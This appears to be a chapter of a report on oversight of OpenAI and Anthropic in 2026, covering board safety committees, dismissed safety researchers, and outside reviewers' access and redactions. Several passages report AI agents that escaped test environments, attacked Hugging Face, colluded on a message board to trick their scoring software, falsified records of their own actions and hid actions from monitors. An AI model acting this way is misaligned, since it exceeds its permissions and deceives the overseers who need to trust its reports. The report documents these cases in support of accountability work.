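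The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety and security in the development and release of models. OpenAI agreed to a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions in this area. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings and receives the same regular information as the directors.

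On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The rule does not mention executives, so the executives who reportedly cited the release schedule may have relied on a reason that directors could not have used. OpenAI could reply that releasing a useful model on time serves its mission, but under that interpretation the rule would forbid very little.

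According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter gave some evidence to the contrary at the Musk trial in 2026, testifying that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, welcomed this testimony but noted that the public lacked details of when and why the committee had stepped in.

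The coalition found other reasons to doubt the committee's strength. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. Apart from Kolter, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who served only the nonprofit. OpenAI had not named one about two months before the deadline.

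The power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage during a test. The committee's right of approval may be more relevant, since it also covers development. But OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether executives needed the committee's approval to restart the hacking tests on 7 July.

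### When a warning stops with executives

A board of part-time directors cannot read every email from a worried employee in a large company, and executives exist partly to decide which problems matter. If two employees write to an executive who wrongly dismisses them, the executive is the one who made the mistake. Delaware law now partly reflects this. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings to the board.

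The board is at fault if it left executives free to decide which safety warnings it would see. The executives who receive a warning are often the people being criticised, and at OpenAI they reportedly had a release date to meet. Directors could list events that staff must always report to them, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, and require a summary of the warnings that executives had rejected. OpenAI's 2025 framework had dropped the promise to send directors safety documents automatically.

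On the public evidence, a court would probably not hold the directors liable. OpenAI had a safety committee with real powers and an anonymous hotline, which is much more than shareholders said Blue Bell and Boeing had. A claim that the directors ignored red flags would require proof that they saw some. In its first announcement of the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the review, but that only shows what the directors did after the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

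The law therefore makes directors who hear nothing harder to sue than directors who hear a warning and respond badly. *Marchand* reduces this advantage by requiring directors to seek out information about the risks most central to the business. For a company that builds agents capable of hacking, losing control of those agents during tests is surely one of those risks. A committee that received thorough briefings before each release but heard little about testing might satisfy a court even though it had missed this risk.

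A better reporting rule might not have been enough in this case. If someone had briefed the committee on 6 July, they could truthfully have said that an internal system had failed, that staff had found and fixed a security flaw, and that tests would soon resume. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand what the agents had been doing, so they could not have explained it to the directors. The team that noticed the agents in May might have been able to, which is a good reason to let safety staff speak to the committee without going through executives.

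### The pauses and the cancelled release

OpenAI's conduct after the attack is the best evidence against the claim that it always put speed first. On 25 July it stopped all work on the research model mainly responsible. It then paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work, which it said caused significant costs and delays. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

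The hold ended two days later, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI then disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, and that a review had found other cases nobody had detected at the time. It paused training of its most advanced models. The following week it announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised, *The New York Times* reported.

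The decision to cancel the finished model shows that, by the autumn of 2026, a warning from OpenAI's staff could stop a launch. Cancelling a finished model is expensive, and a company that cared only about its schedule would have looked for a way to release it. The newspaper does not say whether the executives or the committee made the decision, so the cancellation is weaker evidence about the board.

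It is also weak evidence about how executives treated warnings before July. By the time the researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and state attorneys general were demanding that OpenAI preserve its records. Executives then had strong legal and commercial reasons to listen, whereas the two employees who had emailed them earlier could only warn about what might go wrong.

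## OpenAI, 2026: the dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. The researchers call this a pretext and say the company was punishing them for their safety work. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

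### The researchers and their work

OpenAI's monitoring software reads models' written reasoning, called the chain of thought, which staff also used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning might be more powerful but would be harder to monitor. In 2025 the three researchers and people from several AI companies helped write a paper urging developers to preserve this way of monitoring models.

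*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October, describes their jobs. Korbak, who had previously worked at Anthropic, studied why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also METR's technical contact during its inquiry into the attack. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misaligned behaviour. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing down AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees later signed a petition calling for it.

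### The press report and the leak inquiry

Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed designs for models that would write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

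Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. They wrote to each other on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access.

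On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but said he was worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which delete after a set time. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October.

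Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to *The Information*. The three researchers also deny being the source for its article, which they say undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly accused them of that leak. The sequence of events fits either side's account, because an investigation into one suspected offence can legitimately uncover another, but a company looking for an excuse to dismiss someone might also begin with a broad leak inquiry.

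### OpenAI's statements and the researchers' answers

OpenAI did not name the three researchers in its first statement. It said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations. In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces that statement in full.

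| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape | It had not approved Signal, but his use of the app was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations and used disappearing messages | He checked with his managers, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets | It gave the same answer about Signal |
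| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

Korbak's account has changed slightly. In a post on 8 October, reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had given no details and no reason beyond his communication with METR. He later told *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI's leaders had also cited disappearing messages. He may have seen these as one complaint, since he communicated partly through such messages.

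OpenAI's position on Wang is harder to follow. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three, as a group, of breaking rules on "accessing" information, but a spokeswoman later said that Wang's access was not the problem. OpenAI may have objected to how she used the information, but if so, it has not publicly described what she did wrong.

OpenAI has also not disclosed what information the other two mishandled, who received it, which policy they broke or whether any secret reached a competitor or a journalist. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Their letter mentions rumours about "a shared board-level memo" and says nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about it. OpenAI replied the next day without mentioning the memo, but said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter covered. It is unclear whether this referred to the memo.

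OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the details, but it does not explain why the company would withhold them from the three people concerned. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly and predicted that it would not, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

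The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to avoid developments that would weaken that ability while safety depended on it. Finally, they asked it to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, with clear rules on how employees may take part.

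A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. The promise of clear rules would be the easiest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI could publish the rules.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the Superalignment team, after an internal investigation. It was unclear what they had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

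*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave. He said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and had shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to him, the company reprimanded him for sharing it, then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a leak of material that contained nothing secret. More than a week after he gave this account, OpenAI had not responded.

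He had also declined to sign the staff letter supporting Altman in November 2023, so managers may have had another reason to want him gone. However, OpenAI's concern about leaks extended beyond his case. By mid-January 2024 it was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" (Futurism, *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*).

OpenAI investigated Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and then accused him of breaking its rules on information, as it did with the three researchers in 2026. But he says the company told him explicitly which action it fired him for, whereas the three researchers say it gave them only vague explanations. Aschenbrenner's version is one person's account, and even if it is accurate, different managers may have acted for different reasons two years later.

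In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also dismissed a senior safety executive. According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, she had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI dismissed her after these warnings, but the timing does not show that they were the reason.

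Managers can easily use leak rules against safety staff, who handle secrets every day and often need advice from outsiders. Many of these staff will come close to breaking a rule at some point, so a manager who wants to remove a critic may be able to find a real violation. As in Margaret Mitchell's case at Google, a proven violation would not rule out retaliation.

The stated ground for dismissal can also affect an employee's shares. According to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton wrote in 2024 that the company's onboarding paperwork had historically put vested equity at risk if it dismissed someone for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. It is not publicly known whether the 2026 researchers' contracts contained such a term.

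### Retaliation, a genuine breach or unclear rules?

Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company punished the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, and two had helped outsiders examine one of OpenAI's most embarrassing failures.

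Balesni also says that in the week he left, he asked colleagues why OpenAI was haggling with outside auditors over access that Altman had already promised. thezvi quotes his account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Managers may have resented the question, but it is unlikely to have prompted the inquiry, because the security team had probably inspected his phone by then.

There is also evidence that the dismissals were not retaliation. OpenAI had let the three criticise it openly. Korbak wrote on Twitter that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Hundreds of colleagues had signed the petition for pacing without any reported wave of dismissals. In August, state attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangerous conduct, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's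 Altman to preserve records*. The company's lawyers should have known that dismissing safety researchers a few weeks later would look like retaliation. This gave OpenAI a reason to make sure it had good grounds first, though it does not prove that it had them.

OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it cannot describe without revealing more secrets or inviting a lawsuit. Model designs are unusually sensitive. Anthropic has given METR staff employee-like access to its systems but forbids its own employees from discussing model architectures with them. If one of the OpenAI researchers had described Astra's design to Greenblatt, even a company more open to outside review could have objected. Nobody has publicly shown that this happened, and all three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

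Disappearing messages make it harder to establish whether the researchers leaked information, because neither side can use a deleted message as evidence. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which is a reasonable defence of using it in private chats. But an employee who handles contact with outside investigators has good reason to keep a record, and OpenAI had some cause to be suspicious when it found none.

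The third possibility is that OpenAI punished the researchers for conduct it had previously tolerated. According to their letter, the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", while OpenAI calls its policies "clear". Both statements could be true if OpenAI had plainly banned sharing model designs but had never told staff which apps they could use to talk to METR. OpenAI's statement that it had not approved Signal does not establish that it had told employees not to use it.

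This explanation fits Korbak and Balesni reasonably well, because both sides agree that the two researchers used Signal and disagree about whether that was acceptable. It fits Wang poorly, because unclear rules about outside reviewers have little to do with an executive's email inbox. OpenAI may also have had different reasons for each of the three dismissals, even though they happened at the same time.

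To judge whether the rules were clear, an investigator would need the policies in force in July and August, Korbak's instructions for working with METR, and a record of what OpenAI had authorised Balesni to discuss. Slack messages, records of shared files and sworn testimony from Greenblatt could help show whether any secret got out. The email system's records might show how often Wang opened the executive's messages and whether she forwarded or copied them. Those records would need careful reading, because she says her inbox mixed the executive's emails with her own.

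The best way to test for retaliation would be to compare the three researchers with other employees. The security team called in more people than the three who were dismissed. If some of the others had also used Signal with outside researchers but kept their jobs, an investigator would want to know whether they had been less critical of the company. Messages between the managers who made the decision would matter too, particularly any from before the leak inquiry began. If the researchers sued, they could seek such records under the same California whistleblower law that Devin Kim and Robert Gruendel rely on.

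The public evidence is not enough to tell whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers in retaliation or for a genuine breach. OpenAI holds most of the records that could settle the question and has published none of them, but it might have stayed silent for legal reasons even if the dismissals were justified.

### The effect on other employees

A chilling effect occurs when people stop doing something permitted because they fear punishment. An employer can cause one without intending to, and even without treating anyone unfairly.

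If OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for their criticism, other critics have a reason to keep quiet. If it applied unclear rules after the fact, employees may avoid any contact with outsiders that could later count as a violation. If the researchers did break the rules, their dismissal can have the same effect while the details remain secret, because colleagues do not know how the researchers' conduct differed from their own. In any of these cases, an engineer who messages a METR researcher on Signal about strange test results might stop doing so.

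OpenAI's whistleblower policy may not reassure that engineer. In 2024 a spokesperson said the policy protected the right to raise issues with government agencies, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). METR and Redwood Research are nonprofits, not government agencies, and a researcher with a technical worry may well want their advice long before there is anything to report to a regulator.

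There is little direct evidence that OpenAI's staff are now afraid. Korbak says colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He is in a good position to hear this, but his account is second-hand and supports his side of the dispute. Former employees such as Pamela Mishkin also predicted a chilling effect. thezvi noticed that current employees had not commented publicly. Their silence could be a sign of fear, but it is also normal when a company is in a legal and public relations dispute.

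Comparing behaviour before and after 1 October would give better evidence. OpenAI could count how many concerns employees raised internally, how many of those concerns had names attached, and how often safety researchers consulted outside groups. An anonymous survey might also help, if staff trusted it. Even without those figures, it seems likely that the dismissals made some people more cautious, since three well-known colleagues lost their jobs on the same afternoon and the company has not told the public what they did.

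Whatever the reason for the dismissals, publishing clear rules would limit the damage. Employees would at least know whether they could use Signal, what they could tell METR and whose permission they needed.

### The letter from House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the first report on 1 October by saying it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. He was already pressing the company for information about its security incidents and had complained about its response to an earlier letter.

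On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, which contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Finally, they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

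The letter called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and said OpenAI had fired them for sharing information with an outside safety group. This goes further than the public evidence. The researchers did warn colleagues and managers about dangers, so they are whistleblowers in a broad sense, but they deny giving outsiders any confidential information. The lawmakers had stronger support for their complaint that OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar left out the employees' warnings about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

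No reply to the October letter appears to have become public by early December, though OpenAI may have answered privately. Democrats were in the minority in the House at the time, so they could not issue subpoenas on their own. They take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the documents that OpenAI has so far kept private.

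The researchers do not appear to have filed a legal claim, and no severance terms have become public. All three criticised OpenAI again in November, after it agreed to let METR and three other organisations assess its models. They had feared that the company would use their dismissals to cut METR off. It did not, but they said the new arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. Their criticism suggests that they have not signed a non-disparagement clause, or that OpenAI is not enforcing one.

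## Outside reviewers and the company's power to redact

Outside reviewers can check a company's safety claims, but they depend on the company for evidence and often need its permission to publish. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outsiders who tested a model before release needed prior approval to publish their results, and that it had the final say on which findings went into its own reports. In 2026, METR and other organisations worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic and saw far more than earlier testers had. Both companies kept some power to redact what the reviewers wrote, though the terms varied widely between agreements.

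### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Their report was 91 pages long, and OpenAI's own report, published the same day, was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answered seven questions that they had agreed with OpenAI. Most of the questions were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour.

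OpenAI also chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed not to cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well the company was investigating it. METR had hoped for more. Its proposal for inquiries of this kind would let investigators search training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreed inquiry could establish what the agents had done, but not whether managers should have stopped them earlier.

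The reviewers were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which the company had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of nearly 1,200. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not question the research model mainly responsible, and OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data.

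The reviewers could not read everything in six days, so they handed most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

The reviewers concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how to trick the software scoring them. Some agents had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. OpenAI let the reviewers publish these embarrassing findings.

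The agreement allowed OpenAI to redact anything not already public. Its redactions included some figures and some background on how the main model had been trained and used. The reviewers' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in public, so the reviewers paraphrased others. They negotiated with the company over how to describe each redaction. A statement at the front of the report says that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

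Such a statement cannot show what reviewers chose to tone down. Wijk and colleagues changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after hearing from OpenAI. They also admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Their disclosure was unusually candid, and other reviewers probably feel the same pressure without mentioning it.

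A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

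Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examined three ways the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe, starting with misalignment. It argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from milder misalignment. It rated the overall risk as low.

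METR's assessment followed on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the low rating could become wrong as soon as the models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

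Anthropic had conceded some of this. Its report lists two limitations: models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The disagreement is over how much confidence remains given those limitations.

METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because a detailed account of what its monitoring missed could help someone evade it. Anthropic's policy is to disclose that a redaction exists. Readers cannot tell from this alone whether the missing text is reassuring or alarming, but METR could at least tell them which it was, because it had read the examples.

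METR had no special access for this review, which it based entirely on the internal report and described as relatively lightweight. It assessed Anthropic's argument but did not check the underlying data. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. METR wrote that the company's feedback led to small improvements but did not change any conclusion.

Two weeks later METR published an assessment of another chapter, on AI that speeds up AI research, for which Anthropic had given it extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and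 whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. In a longer study published alongside the review, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI progress.

The October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, appeared without redactions, while METR's work in November lost key evidence to redaction even though METR then had firmer rights. This is probably because METR had access to much more secret material in November. A reviewer with deep access learns more but also has more that the company will want removed, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been.

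### The agreements of October and November

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to a source in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

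The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories fixed in advance. As Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports, METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

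Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds architecture because METR's reviewers may also work with other companies, but says it generally tries to share the details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. The exception for privileged material is reasonable in itself, but senators accused Meta of using privilege to conceal research. METR would have trouble detecting similar abuse at Anthropic because it could not read the documents. No one appears to have accused Anthropic of this.

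METR is so far the only organisation with these terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish.

On 16 November, two months after Altman promised employee-like access, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi both describe the agreements.

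| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, was still under discussion |
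| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misalignment | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help find and fix faults in training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings |

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the most important question in this history. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than inspection.

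In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor might have found employees discussing an ignored warning there. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments do not yet have common standards and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

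### Four clauses in Apollo's agreement

Apollo published more of its terms than the others did. It plans two reports, each setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, even if that information is the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it. METR has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, but Anthropic's right covers only categories of information fixed in advance, while "confidential" could describe almost everything Apollo sees.

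OpenAI is not allowed to request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is welcome, but it will be hard to enforce. An unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will nearly always include something confidential, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality when its real objection is that the finding is unfavourable. To detect this, someone would have to compare the redactions of flattering passages with those of critical ones.

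Tighter rules apply to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo's team may discuss confidential matters only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo may publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

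Requiring confirmation is defensible because employees can be wrong. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman, for example, repeated stories he had never checked. But this rule asks the company under review to confirm what its own staff say about it, so an employee who wants to report a problem without managers finding out cannot safely do so through Apollo. OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, partly over their contact with outsiders, only weeks before it announced these terms.

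If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a safeguard, but a refusal is ambiguous because OpenAI ought to refuse if the employee's claim is false and might also refuse if it is true and damaging.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitoring tool for a week because it was slowing down training. OpenAI declines to confirm this and withholds the tool's logs when Apollo asks for them, citing "technical infeasibility", which the terms allow as a reason, along with security and intellectual property. Apollo would then have to report that it could not establish whether the monitoring had run throughout, even though at least one employee knew that it had not. OpenAI would have redacted nothing and would not have broken any term that Apollo has described.

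OpenAI could quite easily reduce this problem by stating, each time it refused, whether it disputed the claim or was only keeping it secret. A false denial would be much riskier for the company than silence.

### Apollo's complaint about scope

By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving assessors the access it had promised. Meinke said the company was limiting the whole assessment to one part of one model's training. Infobae reported that outside experts had told TechCrunch this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend.

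Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks continued.

Chen's and Meinke's accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Neither denied that the material came from a single, very large training run. Neither publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement it considered wrong. They may mostly disagree about whether Apollo will get any more access.

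One of the four claims Apollo has to assess is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control while in use inside OpenAI. A single training run, however large, is poor evidence for that claim because it doesn't show what OpenAI's staff saw the model do after training. If Chen's list is complete, Meinke has the better argument on this point. But Apollo had months of work ahead, and OpenAI could still provide records of internal use.

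Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient in a memo and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. No date for Apollo's report is public. Transluce had already acknowledged that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

### Reasonable secrecy and lost findings

Some redactions are easy to defend. METR and Redwood Research ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August and found, among other flaws, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Publishing instructions for doing this before OpenAI had fixed the flaw would have been reckless. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

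The pilot's terms went well beyond that need. OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not disclose redactions independently. Hindustan Times reported that METR did say, presumably with OpenAI's agreement, that the company had redacted some of the findings. Security is a good reason to hide the details of a flaw, but it doesn't justify hiding the redaction, because a hacker gains nothing from learning that a paragraph is missing.

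Trade secrets also justify redaction, particularly when the missing detail has little to do with the conclusion. Readers do not need to know how long an agent's transcript was to accept that the agent attacked Hugging Face. It helps if reviewers can compare the full text with the public version. METR could do this in its first assessment of an Anthropic risk report because Anthropic gave it both versions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

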